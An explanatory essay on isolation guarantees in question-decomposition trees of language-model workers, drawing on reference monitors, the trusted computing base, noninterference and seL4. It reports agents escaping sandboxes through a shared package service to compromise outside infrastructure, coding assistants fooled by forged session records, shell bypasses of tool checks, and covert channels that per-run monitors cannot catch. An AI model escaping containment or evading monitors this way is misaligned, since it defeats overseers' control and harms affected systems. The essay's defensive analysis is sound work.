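# The trusted computing base of a question-decomposition tree

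## Question-decomposition trees and the parts that run them

A question-decomposition tree is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. A person or program breaks the question into subquestions, splits those again where necessary, and gives each one to a separate worker, which is one person or one call to a language model. Each worker reads its question and a limited amount of material, writes an answer, and returns it to whoever asked. The worker at the top is the root, and the questions below it are nodes. Ordinary teams also divide up work, but here the designer deliberately shows each worker only part of the material.

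The abstract of a clinical trial report can overstate the results in the report's data tables. To check one report for this, the root worker asks three questions. Node 1 reads the abstract and states its claim. Node 2 reads the tables and states the result. Node 3 sees only those two answers and says whether the result supports the claim.

The check is of little use unless node 2 reads the tables without knowing what the abstract claims. Whoever builds the tree therefore wants an isolation guarantee, which means that nothing in the abstract influences the text node 2 receives. If the abstract were replaced with one that makes the opposite claim and the tables were left alone, node 2 should receive exactly the same text. The guarantee doesn't cover how well node 2 reads that text, or what a model may remember about the trial from its training.

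### From factored cognition to subagents

The idea of a question-decomposition tree is older than the language models that now make such trees inexpensive to run. In January 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a thought experiment called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person has a machine that answers each question by perfectly imitating what that same person would say if they had the machine too. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. This tree of copies never ends, so nobody can build HCH as stated. Christiano offered it as the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely, and granted that it had plenty of problems.

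Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took up the finite version. On its project page, *Factored Cognition*, Ought asks whether people who don't know the big picture can solve difficult problems through small, mostly context-free contributions. For example, a person might have 15 minutes to answer a question and up to 100 fast copies of themselves to delegate to. If each copy also had 100 assistants, there could be 10,000 assistants at the second level. Which tasks would still be out of reach is an open question.

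In a May 2018 talk, Ought (2018) described such a tree in enough detail to build one. Each question gets its own workspace and a different user. That user can reply, take notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions, and has a budget to divide among the subquestions. The workspaces are isolated except for the questions and answers that pass between them. Each user has only a short time, which prevents anyone from building up an understanding of the problem that isn't in the record. Plain text proved too limited for large inputs such as a whole novel, so users could also pass pointers, which are references that the next user can open or pass on unopened.

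The same talk distinguished the worker's "human policy", which maps what a worker sees to what the worker does next, from the machinery's "transition function", which takes that action and produces the next set of workspaces. This distinction matters for everything about isolation because the machinery puts text in front of people.

By December 2018, Ought had run seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, nearly all on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and seven exploratory sessions can't support a much stronger conclusion. Ought also came to describe factored cognition more modestly, as a research question about whether thinking can be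 broken into small pieces. It is not an approach to alignment on its own.

Language models then took over the workers' role. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses one model for every part. The model first lists subquestions, some of which refer to the answers to others. It starts with those that don't refer to other answers, answering each in a new context that contains none of the earlier conversation. It then rewrites the list, replacing the references with the answers, and repeats the process until it signals that it has enough information. A final call to the model answers the original question from the collected subquestions and answers.

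Today the most common trees are probably those inside coding assistants. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, hands side tasks to "subagents", each with its own context. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists default limits of three layers of nesting and twenty subagents at once. Scientists use such trees too. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used an orchestrator, a model that assigns tasks to specialised sub-agents and combines their results. The system produced a computer-checked proof of a central theorem about quantum many-body states, and the core of the proof is about 62,000 lines long.

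### Why designers keep workers apart

The oldest reason for separating contexts is to reduce bias. A model given a hint about the expected answer tends to favor that answer, and its written reasoning may never mention the hint. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected separate contexts to help because a worker that never receives the original question cannot use a hint inside it, provided the subquestion does not repeat the hint. That condition is easy to break. If the root asks node 2, "Do the tables confirm the 30% reduction?", node 2 receives the abstract's claim without opening the abstract.

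Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also argues that a subagent reviewing code does not inherit the assumptions or blind spots of the conversation that produced it. As a rule of thumb, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends a fresh subagent for independent judgement and a fork, which inherits the whole conversation, for continuing the current line of reasoning.

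Designers also want to limit the damage a worker can do if it goes wrong, whether through honest error or because a document it read contained instructions planted for it. A worker that can send only a short answer to the rest of the tree has less opportunity to cause harm there. Christiano once hoped that decomposition could also keep workers from being misled. If misleading a careful person takes an input of at least some minimum complexity, and the tree cuts every input into pieces simpler than that, then no single piece could mislead anyone. He later concluded that the procedure he had proposed for this could not work on its own.

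How well a tree contains damage depends on what its workers share, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. In a second set of experiments, Ought had people take ten-minute turns on programming puzzles, each starting with the previous person's notes. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved 4. Uneven skill explains part of that, but participants also found it hard to be confident that the strangers before them had not introduced bugs, and some of those strangers had.

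Lu and colleagues encountered a subtler version of this problem. Early on, their agents adopted an extra assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but much narrower than intended. Later agents built many lemmas on top of it. The proof checker did not flag the assumption, because the narrower theorem was true, and a human reader had to catch it. Splitting the work into bounded tasks did not stop the mistake from spreading, because the agents built on shared results.

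Commercial systems mostly use sub-agents to save space, because a model can read only so much text at once and a long search produces a lot of it. In *LCM* (2026), a scheme for managing what a model keeps in view, a sub-agent keeps its intermediate steps private and returns only its final answer, so the parent doesn't have to read the rest. For the trial report, node 2 also needs to be shielded from what its parent and sibling have read. A system designed to save space may provide very little of that protection.

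### The working parts

Delegating a single task involves few decisions. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent creates helpers as it runs, using a call with four fields: an instruction, context, a model name and a list of tools. Only the instruction and the model are required. Whoever fills in these fields controls most of what the new helper will see.

The router decides which questions to ask, in what order, and of which worker. In the trial-report tree, the root worker writes the questions, so it does part of the router's job. Ought first expected human managers to handle the scheduling. This was harder for them than expected, so Ought wrote an automatic scheduler, which kept two people from working in the same workspace at once and made sure that subquestions were answered before their parents. In Claude Code, a model chooses a subagent by matching the task against a short description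 of each one available.

The context assembler builds the text that each worker reads. For node 2 it ought to copy out the question and the tables and stop there. Real assemblers add more. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists what reaches a subagent whose context it describes as fresh and isolated:

- a system prompt, plus details of the working environment
- a task message, which the parent model writes
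- the project's standing instructions and memory files
- a snapshot of the state of the code repository
- the full text of any "skills" (packaged instructions) assigned to it
- in some cases, a roster of the other agents it can message

Two built-in types of subagent skip the standing instructions and the snapshot, and no setting makes the other types skip them. A programmer would want most of what a subagent loads, but if somebody has written the trial's main finding in the project's memory file, node 2 will read it before it reaches the tables.

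Workers answer the questions. In its 2018 talk, Ought treated them as having no memory from one workspace to the next, which fits a model call better than a person. Some of Ought's later participants were "oracles", who had unlimited budgets and full background information and directly answered the subquestions from which the experimenters would learn least. This was a sensible way to save time in an experiment about decomposition, but an oracle at node 2 would defeat the purpose because it would already have read the abstract.

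A memory store is any record that outlives one worker's call and that another worker can read. One of Ought's prototypes kept all its state in a database. In the physics project, Lu and colleagues used a persistent memory to carry corrected conventions and rejected proof routes from one session to the next, and a project of that size would be hard to run without one. A memory store also gives node 1 a way to pass information to node 2 if both use the same notes.

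The inference server is the software and hardware that run the model and return its output. One server commonly handles many calls, so the abstract and the tables may pass through the same machine moments apart. The server is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect which questions are asked.

Tools are the programs a worker can call, such as a file reader or a search engine. They are the clearest case in which workers with separate contexts can still have access to the same information. Under the orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between agents, sub-agents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. With those permissions, node 2 could open the trial report and read the abstract. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends making a reviewer read-only, which is good advice when the reviewer might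 alter files, but it would still let node 2 read the report.

Finally, human operators configure the system, approve its requests, read its records and step in when it goes wrong. Lu and colleagues reviewed their agents' work in six rounds and fed the reports back to the orchestrator. An operator who has read everything and can write to the orchestrator can also pass information from the abstract to node 2.

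### Trusted, trustworthy, and the trusted computing base

In security engineering, a part is trusted with respect to a guarantee if its failure can break that guarantee, whether or not anyone has confidence in the part. A part is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will not fail. A cleaner with a key to the records room is trusted as soon as they have the key, but is trustworthy only if somebody has good reason to think they won't misuse it. Calling a part trusted is more a criticism than praise, because each trusted part is one more thing to examine.

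The trusted computing base, or TCB, is the set of such parts. The standard definition, given in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), is all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. In a decomposition tree, we can call a set of parts a TCB for a guarantee if the guarantee holds whenever those parts work correctly, however badly the other parts behave. Adding parts to a TCB always yields another TCB, so the goal is to find a small one.

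For the guarantee on node 2, the context assembler has to be in the trusted computing base, because if it pastes the abstract into node 2's text, correct behaviour elsewhere can't preserve the guarantee. Node 3 can stay outside, provided nothing it writes reaches node 2. If node 3 misreported whether the result supports the claim, the tree would give a wrong answer, but its isolation would be intact because node 2 would still have received exactly the text it should.

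Which parts belong in the trusted computing base (TCB) depends on the guarantee. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a TCB for AI agents that includes the policy engine, the sandbox controls and the layer that mediates requests, but excludes model inference, retrieval and summarizers. This division is reasonable for its aim, which is to prevent unpredictable model output from causing an effect in the world without first passing a deterministic check. It does not work for node 2. A summarizer that condenses the whole report before the tables are separated out can let the abstract influence what node 2 reads, so the summarizer has to be in the TCB. The inference server does too, because it could mix up two calls and give the model the wrong text.

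Shirey sorts components into three classes. Trusted components enforce the policy on others and must work flawlessly. Benign components enforce nothing but hold sensitive permissions, and the designer assumes that any violation they commit will be accidental. The designer must treat untrusted components as deliberately malicious. An unconditional guarantee must hold whatever the workers do, so it puts every worker in the untrusted class.

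The root worker in the trial-report tree is trusted in the sense used here if it has read the abstract and words node 2's question freely, because one careless phrase from it breaks the guarantee. It therefore fits badly among the benign components, even though it has sensitive knowledge and nothing to enforce. The designer can set the wording of node 2's question in advance, or keep both the abstract and node 1's answer from the root until that question has been sent. Otherwise the guarantee depends on the root's good behaviour.

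## The reference monitor and the test for what must be trusted

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Some of them would write and run their own programs, and any of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that a panel of specialists thought existing systems were not secure enough for this, because their designers had planned only for accidents. A malicious user with a legitimate account could take control of most of these systems.

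An unconditional guarantee about a decomposition tree starts from the same suspicion of its workers.

### Anderson's three requirements

The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt to access a program, file or device against a list of what the user or program making the attempt may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs as rows, the things they might access as columns, and permissions such as "read" in the cells. In a grid for the trial-report tree, node 2's row would have "read" in the column for the tables and nothing in the column for the abstract.

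Something has to enforce the grid, and Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a user can alter is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run unchecked, they become part of "the security apparatus", and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

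Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself were counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism would have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The system was not protected from tampering either, since several attempts to break in had already succeeded.

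In a tree, tampering means that a worker changes the machinery that decides what other workers read. Suppose a file lists the documents each worker should receive, and node 1 has a tool that can edit files. Node 1 adds the abstract to node 2's list, and the context assembler, working correctly, delivers it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When a user resumed a saved session, all three accepted a forged record in the session file as a message from the user.

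The second requirement fails when material can bypass the check. Li and colleagues found that the assistants' access checks were built into individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused would succeed from the command line. If node 2 had a command line, it might reach the abstract in a similar way.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a far more serious case. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, agents ran in separate sandboxes (closed-off environments) with restricted network access. The restrictions covered direct connections but did not cover the sandboxes' shared service for downloading software packages. Agents used that service to communicate between runs and to reach the internet, and went on to compromise infrastructure at the AI company Hugging Face and gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

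A system can fail the third requirement without showing any symptoms. An assembler buried in a large agent framework might work correctly every time, yet its designer would have no good grounds for saying so. Testing is of limited help. Anderson pointed out that when a "tiger team" tries to break into a system and finds no flaws, the system's security is still unknown. The assembler's security is likewise unknown if its designer swaps the abstract a hundred times and sees no change in node 2's text.

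Li and colleagues argue convincingly that rules written in a prompt, such as an instruction to node 2 not to open the abstract, meet none of the three requirements. Other text in the prompt can override such a rule, nothing forces the model to consult it, and nobody can analyse a large model well enough to know when it will comply.

### From the monitor to the trusted computing base

The US Department of Defense based the Orange Book, its criteria for evaluating secure computers, on Anderson's requirements. The chapter *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes* uses "trusted computing base" (TCB) for whatever does the monitor's job, whether that is a small kernel, a filter in front of the system or the entire system. The criteria allow the TCB to be the entire system because some products had checking mechanisms too large or complex to meet the third requirement, so a product can have a TCB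 without meeting it. When a manufacturer adds security to a finished product, the TCB tends to cover most of the system, and evaluators can do little except test it. Such products belong in the lower classes.

The same chapter requires of the TCB that "system elements excluded from it need not be trusted to maintain protection". This suggests a way to test whether a proposed TCB is complete, which is to let everything outside it misbehave and check whether the protection still holds.

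Two of Anderson's requirements depend on the monitor's surroundings as much as on the monitor. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) explained this with an imaginary office where clerks with different clearances work in separate rooms and fetch folders from vaults along a hallway. A guard in the hallway checks which vaults each clerk may enter. However good the guard is, the arrangement fails if a door connects the Unclassified office to the Secret one.

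Rushby added that in simple cases a clever layout of corridors could replace the guard, since a clerk cannot enter a vault that no corridor leads to. A designer can do something similar for node 2 with a short program that always joins the same question to the tables and has no access to the abstract. This removes the need to decide at run time what node 2 may see.

### Stating the test

The trial-report tree is small enough that we can state the test for it in full. Let *a* be the abstract and *t* the tables. Let *W* be a complete set of workers, with one function for the root and one for each node. Each function takes a context and returns an output, and it may be random. The definition puts no other limit on these functions, so the workers can be careful, lazy or malicious, and they need not behave like any real model.

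Let *C₂* be everything node 2 can read, with "nobody calls node 2" as one of its possible values. The isolation guarantee is then:

> For every *W*, every *t*, every pair of abstracts *a* and *a′*, and every text *c*,
> Pr(*C₂* = *c* | *a*, *t*, *W*) = Pr(*C₂* = *c* | *a′*, *t*, *W*).

In words, swapping the abstract does not change the chance that node 2 receives any particular text. This is a form of noninterference, a property Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) gives the basic version as a rule that secrets do not flow to public components. In the tree, the abstract is the secret and node 2 is the public component.

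The words "for every *W*" make the guarantee unconditional. A conditional guarantee covers only some sets of workers, such as those in which the root never hints at what it has read. Work on AI agents uses both kinds. *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for protecting an agent's memory, has single-user theorems that hold even if the models reading that memory behave adversarially. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes that the agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not try to break the rules but may mistake planted text for instructions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) instead compares an agent with a reference agent that runs under the same monitor.

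A set of parts is a TCB for this guarantee if the guarantee holds whenever each part in the set behaves as specified, whatever the other parts do with the material they receive. The only limit on the other parts is that they cannot create new connections for themselves, because the parts in the set must prevent that.

Now suppose that the root writes node 2's question knowing only that there is a trial report to check. The router holds back node 1's answer until the root has sent that question. The assembler attaches the tables and ignores any request from the root for more. Compare a run on *a* with a run on *a′*:

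1. The root reads the same thing in both runs, so its question has the same distribution in both, however strange the root is.
2. The assembler joins that question to *t*, which is also the same in both.
3. Node 1 reads different abstracts and may write very different answers, but nothing it writes can reach node 2.

*C₂* therefore has the same distribution in both runs, and the guarantee holds for every set of workers. This argument is a small example of unwinding, a technique Barthe describes. Unwinding reduces a proof about whole runs to lemmas about single steps. Each lemma shows that an observer who could not tell two runs apart before the step still cannot after it.

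The proof fails at its first step if the root reads node 1's answer before it writes to node 2. For example, the root might ask node 2 "Do the tables confirm the reduction?" if node 1 reports a reduction, and "What do the tables show?" if it doesn't. If node 1 reports accurately, node 2 then gets a different question for each of the two abstracts. The claim covers every set of workers, so this one counterexample refutes it.

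This root is therefore trusted even if it has received only node 1's answer and not the abstract. For the root to be correct, the distribution of its questions must not depend on that answer, so keeping the claim out of their wording is not enough.

A different guarantee places different requirements on the same parts. If the designer wanted to keep the tables from affecting node 1, rather than keep the abstract from affecting node 2, the router could release node 1's answer at any time but would have to hold back node 2's.

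Even a single guarantee may have more than one smallest TCB. Suppose node 2 has a file reader that refuses to open the abstract, and the operating system separately denies node 2's account access to the same file. Either check is enough, so node 2 can read the abstract only if both fail. There are therefore two smallest TCBs, one containing each check. Testing one part at a time finds neither, because the guarantee survives when an engineer breaks either check and leaves everything else working. It is safer to propose a TCB and then test whether the guarantee holds if everything outside it fails at once.

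### The trial report, part by part

The table applies the test to both versions of the example. Node 2 has a file reader with a single permission check, so there are no redundant pairs. All the workers can use a shared store of notes, but node 2 should not be able to read anything node 1 has written there. "In" means the part belongs to the smallest TCB for node 2's isolation.

| Part | The worst it could do | Root writes to node 2 before seeing any answer | Root reads node 1's answer first |
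|---|---|---|---|
| Root worker | Put the abstract's claim into node 2's question | Out | **In** |
| Node 1 | Write the claim wherever it can | Out | Out |
| Node 2 | Ask its tools for the abstract | Out | Out |
| Node 3 | Give the wrong verdict | Out | Out |
| Router | Send node 1's answer to node 2 | In | In |
| Context assembler | Paste the abstract into node 2's text | In | In |
| Memory store | Show node 1's notes to node 2 | In | In |
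| Tools and their permission checks | Open the abstract for node 2 | In | In |
| Inference server | Mix up two calls | In | In |
| Human operators | Reword node 2's question after reading the abstract | In | In |

Node 1 stays outside the trusted computing base even in the last column, although the claim reaches the root through it. Node 1 is supposed to state the abstract's claim, so when it works correctly, it gives the root exactly the information that node 2 must not have. Relying on its correctness therefore would not help.

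If the tree sent node 3's criticism back to node 2 and asked for a second attempt, the criticism could include the abstract's claim. Node 3's place in the table would then need to be reconsidered, and the part that writes or filters the second request would have to be in the TCB.

People are easy to leave off a list like this. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, includes the human operator in its TCB whenever they approve an action or a release of data.

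The guarantee is unconditional in the first version, because no worker is in the TCB, but in the second it depends on the root. The designer can make it unconditional again by fixing the question, delaying the answer, or giving the root a pointer that lets it pass node 1's answer to node 3 without reading it.

### What a monitor can learn from one run

If a designer leaves the root as it is and puts a monitor between it and node 2 to catch leading questions, the monitor cannot enforce noninterference exactly. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* proved this in 2000 for any mechanism that watches the steps of one run and stops it when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that each run keeps or breaks on its own, with every violation happening at some definite point. "No worker opens a file outside its folder" is a safety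 property.

Noninterference is not a safety property, because whether node 2's question carries information depends on what the question would have been in other runs. For example, "Do the tables show a reduction?" leaks information about the abstract if the root asks it only when the abstract claims a reduction, but is harmless if the root always asks it. The monitor can't tell these cases apart, because it sees the same words in both.

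Part of Schneider's argument also applies to the tree. If the root picks one of two questions by tossing a coin, regardless of what node 1 has reported, node 2 learns nothing about the abstract from the question. If we then remove every run in which the question does not match the claim, the question reveals the claim, even though each remaining run was acceptable before. Removing runs can never break a safety property, so noninterference is not a safety property.

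In Rushby's office, a leak can consist entirely of permitted steps. A clerk with Secret clearance may read Unclassified folders. Suppose the Unclassified vault holds 26 folders of different sizes, and a filing clerk there fetches them on request. The Secret clerk asks for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest, in that order. If A stands for the smallest folder, B for the next and so on, the requests spell ENIGMA, so the Secret clerk has sent the filing clerk a word even though a guard who checks each trip separately will find nothing wrong.

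Tracking where data came from does not remove the problem if the tracker records only the steps a program ran. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example based on CaMeL, an existing defence for AI agents that attaches security labels to data. A variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program sets it to false unless a bank balance is above a threshold. When the balance is high, the program skips that assignment, so the tracker never marks "rich" as depending on the balance. A later step can then send out the value of "rich", which reveals that the balance is high. A root could leak information in the same way by leaving out a sentence it would normally include.

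*Kairos* (2026) holds back an agent's actions and later releases or refuses them, so it can enforce strictly more rules than a monitor that must allow or refuse each action immediately. This would help with a question that looks suspicious only in light of what the root does next. But a monitor that checks each run separately still cannot determine whether the root would have written the same question after reading a different abstract.

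Schneider explains in a footnote that mechanisms of this kind prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter rule that guarantees its absence. One of the paper's own examples is a rule that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this by recording whether the program has read a file yet. For the tree, the rule becomes "no worker may write to node 2 after receiving anything derived from the abstract". A monitor can check that on a single run, provided it can identify which texts derive from the abstract. The rule will also block a root that has read the claim but written a neutral question, because the monitor cannot detect that the root is harmless.

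How much useful work a strict rule prevents depends on the design. On one set of simulated banking tasks, CaMeL completed about half as many with its policy checks on as with them off. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose enforcement is always on, and it did about as well on those tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. This is only one set of tasks, but the result suggests the loss isn't inevitable.

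Their agent runs in a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and a program can copy or clear a conversation with a model. They used the proof checker Lean to prove a probabilistic noninterference theorem for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run code. They deliberately left one gap, which is that a program may still reveal something by whether it finishes. In CaMeL, an attacker can exploit this kind of gap because the tracking runs inside an ordinary retry loop that is itself untracked. The attacker learns one bit of a secret from whether a run was blocked, and can repeat this until the whole secret is known. A router that retries failed calls could open the same gap in a tree.

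*PACE* (2026), another defence for agents that use tools, uses probabilistic noninterference as a yardstick but does not claim to achieve it. One difficulty it describes is that an agent's behaviour depends on a range of contexts that no audit can list. The guarantee for node 2 is easier to prove because it concerns only the text node 2 receives. In the first version of the tree, the proof does not require predicting what a model will do with the abstract.

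### Trusted processes and the separation kernel

A strict rule creates a new problem when part of the system has to break the rule to do its job. A security kernel is meant to gather everything critical to security in one place, so that security doesn't depend on the rest of the software. Rushby (1981) argued in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that this hadn't happened in practice.

One example is a program that manages a printer queue. It must run at the highest security level so that it can read everybody's files. It should delete each file after printing it, but deleting a low-level file counts as writing to a lower level, which the kernel forbids because it could leak information downwards. Designers therefore made the program a "trusted process", which is allowed to break this rule.

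The ACCAT Guard, a more awkward case, passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a human officer had to approve each message going down. The kernel allowed information to flow only upwards, so every downward message had to go through trusted processes whose purpose was to get around this restriction. Verifying those processes took far more effort than planned. Worse, there was no formal account of how the properties of the kernel and the trusted processes combined to make the whole system secure.

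The root worker can easily become a trusted process in a tree. A designer builds a strict context assembler, finds that some worker must have read everything to ask good questions, and exempts the root. Most of the risk then lies with the root, even if the assembler is flawless.

Rushby responded by giving the kernel a smaller job. A system could be built by giving each component its own machine and connecting the machines with a few cables. Some components would enforce security rules suited to their own tasks. The kernel's only purpose is to reproduce this arrangement on one computer, with no difference that a component could detect. Rushby called it a separation kernel. It does not encode the system's security policy, and the components that enforce the policy need no special privileges from it. An existing example occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data, though it supported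 only a small, fixed set of programs.

The paper illustrates the approach with a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they reach a network. One component handles readable text, another handles the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. The two components also need to exchange some unencrypted information, such as message headers, over a bypass. Rushby put a "censor" on the bypass to check that the traffic looked like legitimate headers. The components on either side can be large and unverified, because the only routes between them run through the censor and the encryption unit. The censor only reduces the room for illicit messages to an acceptable level, so its guarantee is weaker than noninterference, which allows no influence.

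To prove that there are no other routes, Rushby suggested "cutting" the permitted ones and showing that the components are then completely isolated. If two components communicate through a shared object, the designer gives each a separate copy and checks that nothing passes between them. The same method works for a tree: the designer replaces the root's question to node 2 with a fixed dummy and checks whether anything else node 2 reads can vary with the abstract. If nothing else can, the question was the only route from the abstract to node 2, and the designer can concentrate on who writes it.

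A system built on a separation kernel still needs trusted parts, but they are easier to find and examine one at a time than in a system that combines a kernel with exempted processes. The separation kernel also has a property precise enough to prove. The seL4 kernel has a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference that permits information to flow through specified channels.

### Does the model belong in the trusted computing base?

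The test for node 2's isolation allows workers to be arbitrary functions, so it leaves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, outside the TCB. Recent papers on AI agents disagree about whether weights belong in the TCB.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines the TCB as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. It lists the model weights, the system prompt, the machinery that runs tools, the storage of passwords and keys, and the indexes of private documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead treats the model as untrusted and does not even assume that its weights are free of backdoors. Its TCB consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy, the reference monitor and, in systems that track labels, the machinery that tracks them.

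More papers take the second view. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) trusts the code that intercepts actions, tracks where data came from and applies the policy. The paper makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning. *Right to History* (2026) leaves agents outside its TCB because they may produce arbitrary output.

Much of this disagreement arises because the papers cover different assets. Dehghantanha puts the weights in the TCB but also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must validate before running it. These positions are compatible because the listed assets include the integrity of the agent's behaviour, which means that the agent pursues its intended goals and not an attacker's. If an attacker replaces the weights with hostile ones, that property fails, however good the sandbox is.

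*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions and flows of information. If the monitor blocks an action, no violation has occurred, even if the model proposed it maliciously, so this property can hold even when the weights are hostile. Each paper's decision about the weights therefore passes the test for the property that paper addresses.

For the trial-report tree, Dehghantanha's first item has to be split into the weights and the system prompt. The weights are outside the TCB for node 2's isolation. Node 2 reads the system prompt, so whatever writes that prompt has to be inside the TCB. If the guarantee were that node 3 reaches the right verdict, the weights would have to be inside too.

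People still disagree about the value of listing a large model's weights in the TCB. Anderson's third requirement calls for analysis that covers every case, and nobody can currently do that for the weights. Listing them acknowledges that the system depends on them but provides no evidence that they will work. *AgentKernel* (2026) makes a similar admission about the model-based classifiers in its TCB, whose resistance to attack nobody has yet measured for this use.

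A language model can also return to the TCB by writing the security policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that this makes the TCB probabilistic, because no precise specification exists against which to prove the model's output correct. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* assumes that the policy reflects what the user wants. A model that writes the policy is much like a root worker that has read the abstract and writes node 2's question. The monitor or the assembler can carry out its instructions perfectly and still produce the result the designer was trying to prevent.

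## What the seL4 proofs establish and what they assume

An operating system's kernel has full control of the machine. It decides which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so a flaw in the kernel can break any separation between programs. The Linux kernel contains millions of lines of code, including device drivers, file systems and networking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could let someone with ordinary access gain extra privileges.

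A microkernel provides only a few basic services and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel with roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. It provides threads (the units of running code), virtual memory, message passing, access control and interrupts. Drivers and file systems run outside it, with only the access they have been given. Its developers have written a computer-checked proof that the kernel can keep programs apart. seL4 comes closer than most systems to meeting Anderson's demand for a checking mechanism small enough to analyse completely.

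### How capabilities work

A program on seL4 needs a capability for anything it does outside its own code. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one object and the operations its holder may perform on it. The object might be a page of memory, a thread, or a message channel called an endpoint. If one program can only send on an endpoint and another can only receive, messages travel in one direction.

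The kernel keeps every program's capabilities in its own protected memory. A program refers to a capability by its position in a list, as in "send this message using number 5". The program can name any position, but the kernel rejects the request if that position holds no suitable capability. The program can't forge a capability because it can't write to the list.

The same arrangement would work for node 2 of the trial-report tree. If the machinery gave node 2 a list whose only entry was for the data tables, no request from node 2 could retrieve the abstract, however it was worded.

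A program with the "Grant" right on an endpoint can attach capabilities to its messages. A program can also copy a capability with fewer rights, and the holder of the original can revoke the copies. Permissions therefore change while the system runs, so a security proof has to cover every arrangement of permissions that the programs could bring about.

### From the specification to the machine code

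The first proof, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed in 2009, concerns functional correctness. It compares the kernel's C code with a specification, a mathematical description of what the kernel should do in response to each event. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, state the result as a relation between two machines. Let *A* be the specification and *C* the code. For every starting state *s* and every sequence of events *e*:

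> outcomes(*C*, *s*, *e*) ⊆ outcomes(*A*, *s*, *e*)

In words, the code never does anything that the specification doesn't allow. This rules out whole classes of programming error, such as buffer overflows. It does not show that the specification is secure, since a kernel could correctly implement a specification that lets every program read every page of memory. The developers therefore proved separate security theorems about the specification, which is much simpler than the code. They then used the relation above to show that these theorems also hold for the code.

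A proof about C code still leaves the compiler in the trusted computing base (TCB). Heiser (2026) points out that the compiler seL4 uses has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and is probably buggy. It may also interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports a further proof for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors that the machine code matches the C code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted there. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the RISC-V result, which was the first for a 64-bit architecture.

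### What a program can change

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two theorems that limit what a program can do to the rest of the system. Both refer to a policy, which is a graph whose nodes are components and whose arrows are kinds of authority that one component may have over another, such as Read, Write, Send or Grant. The graph summarizes what the capabilities in a running system permit, and it is much simpler than the capabilities themselves, which may number in the hundreds of thousands.

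Let *p* be the policy, *x* the component now running, *s* the state before a call to the kernel, and *s′* the state after it. Write auth(*s*) for all the authority that exists in *s*. Suppose that *p* is well formed for *x*, a condition explained below, and that auth(*s*) ⊆ *p*. Leaving out some technical conditions, which the functional correctness proof supplies, the theorems are:

> Authority confinement: auth(*s′*) ⊆ *p*
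>
> Integrity: changes(*s*, *s′*) ⊆ allowed(*p*, *x*)

Authority confinement means no call can create authority beyond what the policy permits. Integrity means a call by *x* changes only what the policy lets *x* change. For example, *x* may alter anything that belongs to it, and may deliver a message to a component waiting on an endpoint where *x* has Send authority. It may not write to another component's private memory.

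Each theorem covers a single call, but the results extend to long sequences of calls because authority confinement ensures that the next call starts within the policy, and two permitted changes in a row also count as a permitted change.

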